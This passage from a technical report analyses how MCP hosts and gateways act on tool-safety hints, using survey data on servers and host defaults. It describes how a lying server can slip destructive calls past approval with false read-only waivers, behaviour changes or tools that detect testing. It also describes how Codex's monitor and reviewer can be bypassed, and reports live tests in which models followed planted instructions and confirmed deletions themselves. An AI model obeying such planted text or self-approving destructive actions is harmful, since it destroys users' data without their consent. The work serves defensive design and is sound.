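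The inequality assumes that a prompt always prevents the loss. If users catch only a share *r* of bad calls, the prompt prevents an expected loss of *r* × *f* × *L*, and the host should compare that with *k*. In Anthropic's experiment *r* was 13.6%, which would raise the acceptable chance for the irreplaceable lease to about 1 in 540. The acceptable chance rises because the prompt is a weak safeguard, while the expected loss from a false waiver stays the same. A way to restore notes may therefore be worth more than either the prompt or the hint. The cost *k* should also include the attention that each prompt takes away from later ones, though this is hard to price.

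Reviewing a tool lowers *f* and often soon saves more time than it takes. A ten-minute review takes as long as answering 120 five-second prompts. An agent that makes 61 harmless calls per session reaches that number in its second session, and a company with hundreds of users would reach it within a day.

None of this works against a malicious server, because the calculation treats *f* as a fixed chance that doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Such a server receives the arguments of every call and can choose when to make its waiver false.

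Suppose the lying author's `summarize_notes`, marked read-only, handles 1,000 calls. On 999 of them it only reads a scratchpad whose loss would cost the user a cent. On the remaining call it reads a folder of contracts worth $1,000 and deletes it. The waiver is false on one call in a thousand, and the average amount at stake is about $1.01, so the test gives an expected loss of a tenth of a cent per call. The host accepts the waiver because this is far below the 5-cent cost of a prompt. The actual loss is $1 per call, twenty times the cost of the prompt.

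The error comes from multiplying two averages. Let *F* be 1 on a call where the waiver is false and 0 otherwise, and let *L* now vary from call to call. Then

E(*FL*) = E(*F*) E(*L*) + Cov(*F*, *L*),

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, measures how far falsehood and high stakes go together. A careless author's mistakes have no particular tendency to fall on valuable notes, so the last term is small and the test is roughly right. For the liar, the last term is nearly the whole loss. A longer record of good behavior doesn't help. If the host lowers its estimate of *f* with every clean call, the liar only has to wait.

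If a server might be lying, the safe assumption is *f* = 1. The host may then skip the prompt only if the loss from a false waiver would be smaller than *k*. The host can cap the loss below *k*, for example with a read-only token, but then it is relying on the token and does not need the hint.

### A waiver for one call

Even a trusted server can't give a useful waiver for a tool that both reads and deletes, because its fixed hints have to cover the worst case. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes to let the server refine the hints once the host knows the arguments. (The account belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub. A SEP is a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the form in which developers suggest changes to MCP.)

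Under the proposal, a host can send a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and intended arguments before calling `manage_files`. The server returns a complete tool definition with hints for that operation. In the proposal's example, the argument is `"action": "read"`, and the returned hints mark the tool as read-only instead of destructive. If the server doesn't support the request, the host uses the ordinary hints.

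The answer is a waiver for a single call. If it comes from an untrusted server, it can at most cancel that server's own warning, so a host with a baseline of 2 will still ask about every read. The proposal reduces needless prompts mainly for trusted servers and for low-baseline hosts that ask only because of a warning.

A host needs more reason to trust a refined hint than a fixed one. A reviewer can compare a fixed hint with the tool's code, but a refined hint comes from a second piece of code that has to predict what the tool will do. That is simple when an argument is "read" or "delete", but `execute_sql` takes free text, and a query that looks like a read may call a stored function that changes data. If a developer later adds an action to the tool and forgets to update the code that classifies actions, the hint will be wrong for the new action. The host must also make the call with the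 same arguments it asked about, because otherwise the hint describes a different call.

Another risk is that the request sends the arguments to the server before anyone has approved the call. If a planted instruction has led the model to put bank details in the arguments, those details will have left the host by the time the user sees a prompt. In the example, the host sends only the `action` argument. With other tools, a careful host could likewise hold back free text until the user has approved the call.

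In the discussion of the proposal, SamMorrowDrums writes that a host can skip the request if it wasn't going to prompt anyway, since the fixed hints are meant to represent the worst case. That is reasonable for a correctly labeled tool. But many tools have no hints, and a host that runs them without prompting would miss a warning that appears only in the refined answer.

The proposal also mentions a possible extension, left for later, that would let a server state which permissions a given set of arguments needs. SamMorrowDrums explains that GitHub's server currently has to request access to all of a user's repositories even when the user only wants public data, because one tool covers both. If the host could obtain a token limited to the permissions a call needs, the system that checks the token would enforce the server's claim about that call.

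### Sensitivity that rises and never falls

A companion proposal, SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, concerns the data that tools return. According to a summary by SamMorrowDrums, servers could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or showing signs of malicious activity, and could mark individual items when a search returns a mixture. Requests would pass these marks on to later tools.

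In Dumbris's account of the proposal, sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, and the yes/no marks combine by union, so one "true" makes the whole session "true". Once the agent has read the note with the user's bank details, the session stays sensitive, even if a recipe server marks its own result as harmless.

Taking the union works like taking the highest caution level. It fits here because the bank details stay in the model's context after it reads them, so a later harmless result doesn't make the session safer. The union is cautious only because "true" means more risk for each of these marks. If it were applied to `readOnlyHint`, where "true" means less risk, one read-only tool would be enough to mark the whole session as read-only. The drawback of the rule is that long sessions tend to end up marked sensitive, and the user may have to start a new one to get rid of the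 extra prompts.

Neither proposal is part of the protocol. SamMorrowDrums opened SEP-1862 in November 2025, and it became a draft with a sponsor on February 4, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April 2026 for the group that discusses the hints, lists both proposals as drafts and treats hints that change between calls as an open question. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal enters the specification only after more than half of the core maintainers vote for it and its author supplies the final text, plus conformance tests if it changes the protocol's behavior.

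As of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index listed neither proposal as accepted or final. Neither appears in the protocol's November 16 roadmap, which sets the next release for March 30, 2027, and requires older proposals to have the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review. Both may still be adopted, but a host's developers can't assume that the servers they connect to will support either feature.

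### When the hints change

Hints can change whenever the host fetches the tool list again, and the reasons for trusting the old hints may not apply to the new ones. For example, if a reviewer checked a server when `delete_note` was marked destructive, and an update then marks it read-only, nobody has checked the new claim.

The host should apply a change toward more caution immediately, but hold a change toward less caution until someone approves it. The approver should be whoever vouched for the server, such as the administrator who reviewed it, because a user in the middle of a task is likely to click yes without checking. To follow this rule, the host has to store the hints it last accepted and compare new ones with them field by field, because one update can tighten one hint and loosen another.

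| Change in a trusted server's tool | What the host does |
|---|---|
| `destructiveHint` goes from false to true | applies the warning from the next call |
| `readOnlyHint` goes from false to true | keeps the old level until someone approves the change |
| `destructiveHint: true` disappears | keeps the warning if its own default for an empty field is laxer |
| `readOnlyHint` stays true, but the description or arguments change | suspends the waiver until someone has looked at the new version |

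The last row is easy to overlook. If the company adds a `purge` argument to `search_notes`, the old waiver covers an argument the reviewer never saw, even though no hint has changed.

Some security tools detect such changes with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's definition that changes when the definition does. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines one that covers a tool's description and schema, to catch "rug pulls", in which a previously safe tool turns harmful. That fingerprint stays the same if only the hints change, so a host that relies on waivers should include the hints as well. Even with the hints included, a fingerprint shows only that something changed, so the host has to compare the old and new values to learn whether the change adds caution or waives it.

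Dumbris suggests that a proxy such as MCPProxy could flag a tool's change from read-only to destructive, or the reverse, as suspicious. Recording both changes is sensible, but treating them alike would discourage an honest author from adding a warning that the tool should have had from the start.

"At once" can only mean as soon as the host learns of the change. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the current revision of MCP lets servers state how long a host may reuse a tool list. A host still using its stored copy may therefore receive a new warning late, but the same delay does no harm for waivers.

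*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) goes further by having an operator write a contract for what each tool may do, which no declaration by the server can loosen. The contract records the tool's name, permitted versions, argument schema, need for confirmation and place on a scale from read-only through write to destructive. Before each call, the program compares the request with the contract in up to ten checks and returns the most severe result: allow, warn, hold for review or block.

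The program is stricter about changes toward danger than the rule for updates is. If a request is marked destructive and the contract permits only writing, the program blocks it by default, whereas a host following the asymmetric rule would ask the user. Blocking makes sense for an operator who approved one specific behavior, but a company that adds a missing warning breaks its own tool until the operator revises the contract.

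Missing information is a problem here too. The program checks the declared side effects only if the request declares any, and flags missing confirmation only if the request explicitly records that there was none, so a request with both fields empty passes both checks. ToolContractGate also stores values modeled on the MCP hints, but the checks use its own fields, so changing `readOnlyHint` alone wouldn't trigger them. Gupta leaves the host to supply trustworthy information and act on the result.

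In a test on 45 invented cases, the program flagged all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, holding 3 for review and letting 3 oversized requests through with a warning. It allowed all 10 safe ones. A simpler version that checked only the arguments caught 8 of the 35. Gupta presents the cases as a test of whether the checks cover the faults they target, so the perfect score shows that the program works as designed. How often it would stop legitimate calls in a working company is unknown.

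None of the 45 cases involves a tool whose behavior changes while its name and declarations stay the same, which Gupta treats as a separate problem. Comparing declarations can't reveal such a change. If the notebook company rewrites `search_notes` to delete what it finds but leaves its definition unchanged, the stored hints, the fingerprint and the contract will all still match. A reviewer might catch the change by running the tool again on a notebook of disposable notes, unless the new code detects that it is being tested.

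## How individual hosts use the hints

If the notebook company publishes `delete_note` without any hints, the open-source agent Goose runs the call immediately in its default setup. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, waits for the user's approval. One of the policies in Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar*, a guide to software that sits between hosts and servers, hides the tool from the model.

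The table compares what each host does with a tool that has no hints, whether a warning makes the host more cautious, whether a waiver makes it less cautious, and whether the answer depends on whether it trusts the server. The table covers default settings unless a row names a mode. "Not checked" means the question is still open, not that the host has no such rule.

| Host and version | No hints | Effect of a warning | Effect of a waiver | Role of trust in the server |
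|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, auto mode, about March 2026 | runs | asks | none, since the call would run anyway | none in the rule itself |
| Codex CLI, auto mode, commit c6fce1ca | asks | cancels a read-only claim | runs | the user can choose another mode for a server |
| Codex CLI, writes mode, July 2026 | asks | cancels a read-only claim | runs if marked read-only | as above |
| VS Code, commit ebbfd298 | asks | none before the call | runs if marked read-only | no prompt for sandboxed servers |
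| Gemini CLI, commit 7fe11fd5 | asks | none | none | not checked |
| Goose, commit ee8500d5 | runs | none | none | not checked |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop, 2026 | asks, or a model reviews the call (inferred) | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| ChatGPT | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Stacklok's read-only policy, May 2026 | refuses | none, since it refuses anyway | permits if marked read-only | an administrator assigns policies to each server |

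The rows that list a commit (a saved version of a program's source code) are based on work by Yao and colleagues, who had an AI coding agent trace an ordinary tool call through each open-source host. A second agent from a different vendor retraced 20 of the 41 hosts and agreed with the first on all 20.

### Codex CLI

OpenAI changed Codex's default rule during 2026. *add(core): arc_monitor*, a source code change from about March, shows the earlier rule. In that version, Codex looks up the tool's hints and decides whether the call needs approval, using the check that *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* had corrected. If the server sent no hints, the call doesn't need approval, and Codex runs it in auto mode, the default. When Codex asks for approval, the user can allow the call once, allow the tool for the session, allow it permanently or cancel. In auto mode, Codex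 doesn't ask a user who has given it full access, whatever the hints.

The version that Yao and colleagues examined asks about every tool, with two exceptions. One is for tools declared read-only and not destructive, the other for tools declared non-destructive and closed-world. In Python, the two rules look roughly like this, if "not destructive" in the first exception means that the server sent no destructive warning:

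```python
def asks_in_march(h):
    if h.get("destructiveHint") is True:
        return True
    return h.get("readOnlyHint") is False and h.get("openWorldHint") is True

def asks_later(h):
    if h.get("destructiveHint") is True:
        return True
    if h.get("readOnlyHint") is True:
        return False
    return not (h.get("destructiveHint") is False
                and h.get("openWorldHint") is False)
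```

OpenAI's documentation page *Agent approvals & security* confirms only the first test in each function. It also mentions approval for app tools that "advertise side effects", which fits the March rule at least as well as the later one. *The Writes Mode* (2026), a July article about Codex on Daniel Vaughan's website, also says that unlabeled tools run in auto mode, but Yao and colleagues contradict it. Their account is the better guide because it is more direct and appeared four months later, though OpenAI's documentation doesn't settle which is right.

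The next table follows several versions of `delete_note` through both rules and through "writes" mode, a stricter setting that OpenAI added in July.

| What the server declares for `delete_note` | Auto mode, March | Auto mode, later | Writes mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | runs | asks | asks |
| all four hints, honestly | asks | asks | asks |
| only `readOnlyHint: true` | runs | runs | runs |
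| `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false` | runs | runs | asks |
| only `destructiveHint: false` | runs | asks | asks |
| `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true` | asks | asks | asks |

A lying author can get past the later rule in two ways. One is to claim that the tool is read-only. The other is to change only `destructiveHint` to false, which works because the notebook really is a closed domain and the honest labels already include `openWorldHint: false`. A careless author could create the same false label by copying the hints from a tool that appends a line to a note.

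OpenAI's later rule is safer than its March rule, even though only the March rule followed the asymmetric rule. The March baseline was 0, so waivers had nothing to lower. OpenAI then raised the baseline to 2 but let waivers bring it back down to 0. Whatever hints a server sends, the later rule prompts the user whenever the March rule would have. Both rules prompt for a tool declared destructive, and a tool declared open-world and not read-only fits neither of the later rule's exceptions. The change protects users of unlabeled servers but does little for users of the lying server, because its author can avoid the prompt by filling in the right field.

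This change made warnings mostly redundant. A destructive hint used to raise the level from 0 to 2. Now Codex would ask for approval even if the server sent no hints, so a destructive hint changes the outcome only when the same server has also sent a waiver. To follow the asymmetric rule, Codex would have to withhold both exceptions from servers that nobody has vouched for.

Elsewhere, the March code responds to warnings more usefully. Users can set a tool to run without approval, which is a baseline of 0. If such a tool carries a destructive hint, Codex first sends the call to an online safety monitor, which can let it through, have Codex ask the user, or stop it. Tools without a warning skip this check. The warning therefore adds a safeguard that usually requires none of the user's attention. The server can't disable its own tool with a hint, because any block depends on the monitor's assessment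 of the call. The safeguard can fail if the monitor malfunctions. In one test, the monitor replies in an outdated format, and Codex treats the reply as permission. The call then returns to the baseline, which the asymmetric rule allows.

Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. This reviewer is stricter about faults, since an action doesn't run if the review crashes, times out or produces an unreadable answer. But according to OpenAI, it reviews only actions that already need approval, so a deletion falsely marked read-only skips both the reviewer and the user. *The Writes Mode* counts this limit on what gets reviewed as an advantage, because the reviewer has less to do.

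*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, another article on Vaughan's site, is too optimistic in concluding that a malicious server with false hints can't get around Codex's defenses if the sandbox and the reviewer are set up properly. The reviewer never receives the call, and the sandbox confines the commands that Codex runs on the user's machine, not the code on the notebook company's computers. Even when the reviewer does receive a call, part of its evidence comes from the server. In the March code, the request includes the tool's hints and any title and description.

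The same article describes a setting, `destructive_enabled = false`, that makes Codex refuse every tool from an app that declares itself destructive. A user or administrator has to choose it, so it doesn't conflict with the ceiling on what a warning can do. But it mainly penalizes honest servers. The article notes that a tool that writes data but is marked read-only still runs under it.

### Writes mode and trust in Codex

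The case for writes mode is that it saves prompts. *The Writes Mode* reports that before July, people using a server with both reading and writing tools could either accept constant prompts about harmless reads or silence prompts about writes they wanted to see. In writes mode, Codex runs tools marked read-only without asking and asks about all others. It also removes the options to approve a tool for the session or permanently, so one approval can't cover later changes.

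For the user with forty old notes, the search and the sixty reads run without a prompt. Each of the forty deletions then brings up its own approval box, because the user can't approve them as a group. The user is asked about the right calls, but still has to pay attention through forty nearly identical questions.

Codex doesn't ask whether a server deserves to have its read-only claims believed. The user can answer that question through the settings, though. In April 2026, Matthew Zeng of OpenAI's Codex project extended per-server approval modes to servers that users add themselves. The commit to Codex's *Configuration* file gives the order of precedence: a setting for the individual tool comes first, then the server's default, then auto mode. For apps, which use the same setting, a cautious user could write:

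```toml
[apps._default]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"

[apps.notebook]
default_tools_approval_mode = "writes"
```

The first setting makes Codex ask about every tool, so a waiver from an unknown app has no effect. The second lets Codex accept the notebook app's read-only labels, because the user has decided they are reliable. Together, the two settings follow the asymmetric rule, but only if the user changes the default.

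### VS Code

VS Code also asks before an MCP call by default. Its one exception based on hints, according to Yao and colleagues, is for tools marked read-only. It asks before running `delete_note` if the tool is unlabeled or honestly labeled, but runs it without asking if the tool is falsely marked read-only.

VS Code is stricter than Codex's auto mode about the second kind of lie. If the author claims that `delete_note` is non-destructive and closed-world, Codex runs it without a prompt, while VS Code prompts the user first. Yao and colleagues recommend this narrower exception for hosts that want to catch tools with a false `destructiveHint: false`, and acknowledge that it means more prompts. In the notebook, the extra prompts would be for `archive_note`, which an honest author labels non-destructive and closed-world.

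In VS Code, the destructive hint changes nothing before the call. It probably doesn't even override a read-only claim, so a tool with both labels would probably run without asking the user, as it did in Codex before OpenAI's correction. VS Code does act on an open-world warning after the call, if Nuri's 2025 account still holds. The editor therefore trusts a server's claim that a tool is harmless as well as its warning that the output may not be.

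The read-only exception breaks the asymmetric rule, because any server can label its tools read-only. The exception makes sense if installing a server counts as trusting it, as most hosts assumed in early 2026. This report did not check Microsoft's reasons. The exception for sandboxed servers is easier to defend, because a server can't obtain it by changing how it describes itself.

### Gemini CLI, Goose, Claude and ChatGPT

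By default, Gemini CLI asks the user to confirm every call and ignores the hints, so all three versions of `delete_note` trigger a prompt, including the false one. This follows the asymmetric rule, but the user must also answer the sixty-one prompts about searching and reading. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, now has a language model decide on calls by default instead.

Gemini CLI can also conflict with a server that requires its own confirmation. It doesn't relay elicitation requests, which are questions a server sends to the user through the host. If the notebook company's server requires its own confirmation before a deletion, the user can approve the deletion in Gemini CLI and the server will still refuse the call, because it has no way to learn of that approval.

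By default, Goose has no approval step, so it forwards calls to all three versions of `delete_note` immediately. It does relay elicitation, so an honest company's server can still ask the user before deleting anything, though a liar's server won't. Goose's baseline is 0, which leaves no caution for a server to waive, so it trivially satisfies the asymmetric rule's guarantee. But it also discards the warnings that would make the rule useful. Goose makes better use of warnings in the mode Nuri described in 2025, where it always asks about a tool declared not read-only.

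Yao and colleagues coded seven closed-source applications from documentation, including Claude Code and Claude Desktop. They published no separate result for either, but their pooled figures imply that both require approval for nearly every destructive call or block it. Destructive tools ran without enforced approval in 60.7% of host–tool pairs across the 25 open-source applications, and in 47.5% across all 32 applications. Multiplying each share by its number of applications gives 1,517.5 and 1,520, so the seven closed-source applications together added only about 2.5 percentage points. A single application without an approval step would have added more than 90.

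Approval needn't come from the user. For Qwen Code, the researchers didn't count a call as unapproved if a language model decided whether to allow it, and they may have treated Claude Code's auto mode the same way. The inference is also weak evidence about waivers, because the published percentages are rounded and one of the seven applications could still skip the prompt for tools whose hints mark them as safe.

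ChatGPT isn't among the 48 hosts in the study. The rule in Codex doesn't show how ChatGPT uses the hints, even though the same company makes both, because the rule is part of Codex's own code.

### A policy between host and server

An organization whose employees use several hosts can apply the same rule to all of them by placing a gateway in front of the servers. Stacklok's May 2026 guide shows how to do this with its ToolHive platform and Cedar, a language for writing access rules. ToolHive checks each call against the rules before the server receives it. It takes the hints from the server's tool list, not the call, so a compromised host can't relabel `delete_note` when it sends the call.

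Cedar refuses whatever no rule permits. One of Stacklok's ready-made policies permits tools marked read-only, along with tools marked both non-destructive and closed-world. Codex's later rule makes nearly the same two exceptions, but Codex asks about all other tools, while ToolHive refuses to call them and hides them from the list that the host receives. Stacklok's policy is laxer than Codex's rule in one respect, since it permits a tool marked read-only even if the tool is also marked destructive.

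In Cedar, a hint that the server didn't send has no value, not even false. A rule that compares it with `true` fails with an error, and ToolHive treats the error as a refusal. Stacklok therefore tells administrators to check first that the hint exists, using the `has` operator. If a policy's only rule for tool calls permits read-only tools, a call to an unlabeled tool is refused with or without this check, because no rule permits the call if the check is there and the error blocks it if the check is missing.

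The difference appears when a policy has a second rule. Another of Stacklok's policies lets administrators call any tool and everyone else call only read-only ones. If the read-only rule doesn't test whether a tool has the label, it produces an error when an administrator calls an unlabeled tool, and ToolHive refuses the call even though the administrator rule allows it.

That mistake is at least on the safe side. Adding the test can be the dangerous choice when a rule forbids something. Suppose a company permits all tool calls and then adds a rule against destructive tools. (In Cedar, a `forbid` rule overrides any permission.) Its developers could write the condition in three ways:

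```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource.destructiveHint == true };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when { resource has destructiveHint && resource.destructiveHint == true };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
unless { resource has destructiveHint && resource.destructiveHint == false };
```

| Rule | `delete_note` without hints | Declared destructive | Declared non-destructive |
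|---|---|---|---|
| `when`, without the test | refuses, because of the error | refuses | permits |
| `when`, with the test | permits | refuses | permits |
| `unless`, with the test | refuses | refuses | permits |

The first version refuses the unlabeled tool only because ToolHive blocks calls on errors. A gateway that skipped a faulty rule and went on to the next would let the deletion through. The second version follows Stacklok's advice exactly and treats a missing hint as a waiver. The third refuses unless the server has explicitly labeled the tool non-destructive, which matches the protocol's default of assuming that an unlabeled tool is destructive. None of the three protects against a server that labels a destructive tool non-destructive.

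Stacklok's ready-made policies follow the asymmetric rule when a server gives no hints, but break it by letting hints waive caution. They refuse by default, which is already the highest level of restriction, so hints can only loosen it. Stacklok's reason for using hints is that lists of permitted tool names don't scale, because somebody has to know every name in advance, while a rule based on hints also covers tools that don't exist yet. The risk is that if the notebook company adds a tool called `purge_notes` and marks it read-only, the gateway will permit it without anyone having looked at it.

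Stacklok concedes that a server from an untrusted source could send a false read-only hint, and offers its own registry as a reason to trust the hints. It verifies cryptographic evidence of where each registry server's package came from. This keeps out impostors but doesn't catch false hints from a careless author. Checking the hints against the source code would provide a much better reason to let a hint waive caution. In May 2026, Stacklok was still adding that check to its review, but it already told customers that they could treat hints from registry servers as "genuine policy inputs".

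Administrators can set a different policy for each server, so they don't have to extend that trust to all of them. They can use the read-only policy for a server whose hints someone has compared with its code. They can't inspect the code of the notebook company's remote server, so they can permit its `search_notes` and `read_note` tools by name, without relying on its hints.

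## What surveys of hosts and servers found

Codex's stricter settings and Stacklok's policies protect only the people who turn them on. Everyone else gets the defaults of the host and the server. The host can ask the user for approval before it forwards a call, or the server can ask through elicitation. Yao and colleagues measured how often either happens by default, using tools from the official registry and 41 open-source hosts.

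### What servers do before a destructive call

The registry linked to 17,554 public repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, not counting forks and archived projects. Yao and colleagues took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. Their flagging program marked 1,995 of the 16,711 tools it found in these 1,000 repositories as possibly destructive, and they sampled 366 of those. Two language models from different companies independently read each sampled tool's code, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

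Two people then labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models' labels for the kind of confirmation on 58 tools. They felt sure whether a tool was destructive for 56 tools, and agreed with the models' labels on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labeled as destructive something the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The confirmation labels look reliable, but the count of destructive tools is probably somewhat high. Applying the audit's error rates would remove about 12% of them.

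The flagging program was the weak part. In the 40 repositories that the researchers listed in full, it missed 83% of the destructive tools, counting those it never found at all. They added the missed tools to their estimate for the registry:

| What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| sends no warning and asks for no confirmation | 70% | 43–88% |
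| sends a warning but asks for no confirmation | 20% | 6–44% |
| asks for a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% | 4.4–16% |
| asks the user, but runs anyway if the host can't show the question | 0.2% | not given |
| refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% | not given |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (interval 82% to 95%) have no confirmation on the server's side, counting the top two rows together. That total is much more certain than the split between the rows. The missed tools came from only 17 repositories, and Afsar found that authors tend to put hints on all of a server's tools or on none, so one repository can move many tools from one row to the other.

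When a server lets the model confirm an action itself, the confirmation is usually an extra argument. For example, a `delete_note` tool refuses the first call and replies that the caller must set `confirm=true`. The model then repeats the call with that argument, and no person is involved. In the live runs with planted instructions, models that tried the planted deletion on such a server succeeded 299 times out of 344 (calculated). Across all versions of the test server, four of the five models together carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth did so in none of its 240 runs.

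### Servers that can't reach the user

Elicitation is the protocol's built-in way for a server to ask the user a question, but only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it. In 19 of them, a total of 168 tools prompt the user by default before doing something destructive.

Yao and colleagues studied 168 tools that normally ask a question before acting, to see what they do when the host can't show it. Thirty-eight refuse to act, 30 go ahead, and 100 fall back on an argument that the model can set. So 130 of the 168 tools (77%) can run without an answer from anyone.

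Some developers leave out confirmation because they expect the host to ask. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the hosts in the study don't gate these calls, and 26 of the 32 without an approval step also don't show elicitation questions by default. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a whole database asks for confirmation if it can and otherwise proceeds. When connected to Cline or LibreChat in their default setups, it drops the database without anyone's approval.

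The choice can differ between tools on the same server. Harness' *Approvals and safety* documents a server for managing software deployments. When the host can't relay a question, the tools for creating, updating and executing things run anyway, and only the delete tool stops. Executing a deployment pipeline can also do damage that is hard to undo, so stopping only deletions may not be enough.

The same server has its own version of the asymmetric rule. Its operator sets a risk level up to which operations need no confirmation, and an individual session can lower that level but not raise it. Here the server is the side being protected, and it accepts input from the host only when that input adds caution.

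Docker's access controls always take the stricter option. Under Docker's *MCP access policies*, a request that needs approval fails if the session can't handle elicitation. Docker also warns that an autonomous client can answer an approval request automatically, so a "yes" from the host doesn't prove that a person gave it. Yao and colleagues' estimates assume that hosts honestly report whether a person approved.

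### Pairing tools with hosts

How often a person gets to decide depends on both the server and the host, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen to a call under both sides' defaults. Multiplying gives 6,725 pairs for the 25 applications and 11,029 for all 41 hosts, the other 16 of which are SDKs. They weighted each tool by the number of registry tools it represents.

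For each pair, they checked whether the host prompts before running that tool. If it does, the pair has an approval step. If not, the outcome depends on what the server does and whether the host can show the server's question.

| What happens by default | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| the host prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| the server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| the server asks in another way, such as a web page | 0.9% | 1.1% |
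| the server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| a language model decides (Qwen Code) | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| the call runs with no approval step | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The result in the last row mostly reflects which hosts are on the list. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers make up for little of that. The result fell to 47.5% when the researchers added seven closed-source applications. It also gives each application the same weight regardless of how many users it has, and ignores how often agents call each tool. It measures how well the available hosts and servers fit together, and can't be read as the chance that someone's next deletion will run without asking them.

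None of the 16 SDKs has an approval step by default, which may be reasonable if their makers expect application developers to add one. Seven have a dedicated approval option that is off until a developer turns it on, and five have a general hook that can run a check before each call. The other four have neither. Some applications have checks too narrow to catch an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for example, prompts only for blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files.

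Waivers currently make little difference to these results. Eight of the applications ask before ordinary calls. If they asked about every destructive tool, the share would be 32.0% (arithmetic). The measured share is 31.9%, so the exceptions that Codex CLI and VS Code make for tools marked safe exempt very few of the sampled tools. Warnings also make little difference, because almost no host acts on them, although a fifth of destructive tools carry a warning and ask for no confirmation themselves.

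### The price of other defaults

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs for three changes in default behavior. To measure needless questions, they counted the pairs in which the user would face a question about a flagged tool that turned out to be harmless. The table adds two policies that they didn't calculate, both marked as arithmetic.

| Default policy, 25 applications | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Harmless flagged pairs that trigger a question |
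|---|---|---|
| as shipped | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| every host shows elicitation questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| hosts with no approval step ask about declared warnings | at most 38% (arithmetic) | unknown |
| every host asks unless the server declares the tool safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| every host asks about every tool | 0% (arithmetic) | 100% (arithmetic) |
| every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0%, but 71.0% end in refusal | 32.5% |

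Even if every host supported elicitation, it would achieve little because most destructive tools never request confirmation. Making every tool refuse to run without an answer would stop all unapproved calls, but the tools would stop working on most hosts, which can't relay the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call when the host prompts, but the server would still refuse it because it can't detect that approval. The researchers suggest that the protocol should let a host declare that it obtains approval itself.

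The third row shows the asymmetric rule with a baseline of 0. Among flagged destructive tools, 35% carry a warning but have no confirmation. If the 16 applications without an approval step required approval for those tools, the unapproved share would fall by 16/25 × 35%, or 22.4 points, to about 38%. It could fall further, since some tools with a weak confirmation may also carry a warning.

That result overstates how well warnings cover destructive tools, because the program flagged tools partly on the basis of destructive hints. Among all destructive tools, 70% have neither a warning nor a confirmation, so a host that runs every tool without a warning would still run at least that share of them without asking. The lower end of the interval is 43%, so there is some chance that warnings cover more than half. On the central estimate, though, they miss most destructive tools, and a host that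 relies on them needs a stricter baseline.

This policy would probably cause few needless questions, because the host asks only about tools that their own servers declare destructive. If a host's developers have ruled out a strict baseline, heeding these warnings is therefore an improvement that interrupts users little, though it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### What the remaining 5.4% consists of

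If the host asks the user for approval unless the server declares the tool safe, most of the unapproved pairs are eliminated. But this policy breaks the asymmetric rule, because any server can avoid the question by sending a waiver. The measured 5.4% are the cases that accepting those waivers leaves unapproved, in which servers mark destructive tools as read-only or non-destructive and don't confirm their use in any other way.

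The fourth and fifth rows of the table show the effect of the asymmetric rule with a strict baseline. Refusing all waivers would remove the last 5.4 points of unapproved pairs, but would raise the share of harmless flagged pairs with a question by another 17.4 points (calculated). Moving from today's defaults to asking unless declared safe removes 55.3 points of unapproved pairs and adds 50.1 points of needless questions. For each point of needless questions added, refusing waivers removes less than a third as much (calculated).

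Yao and colleagues assume that servers are honest, and on that assumption these figures seem to favor accepting waivers. Their 5.4% counts mistakes and loose definitions in the current registry, so it doesn't show how much a hostile server could do. Whoever wrote the deceptive `summarize_notes` can send a waiver for every tool, and then all of that server's deletions run without the user's approval.

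The estimate also assumes that hints would stay the same if hosts changed. Few hosts act on a waiver today, so server authors gain little by sending one. If every host began to prompt about unlabeled tools, honest authors would label their harmless tools, and the 82.6% would fall. Careless authors would have the same reason to copy a read-only hint onto all their tools, so the 5.4% could rise.

Some of the 5.4% may not be mistakes. The researchers count sending a message as destructive, but `destructiveHint` distinguishes changes that may destroy something from changes that only add, so a developer could mark `send_email` as non-destructive and still follow the schema. The models also labeled some reversible actions destructive. The human audit would remove about 12% of the destructive tools, so disputed labels could in principle account for all of the 5.4%, although the published figures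 don't show whether the two groups overlap.

The 5.4% figure may also be too low, because it covers only tools that the program flagged. With unflagged tools included, the share for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the program had never found carry no hints, so the host would ask about them.

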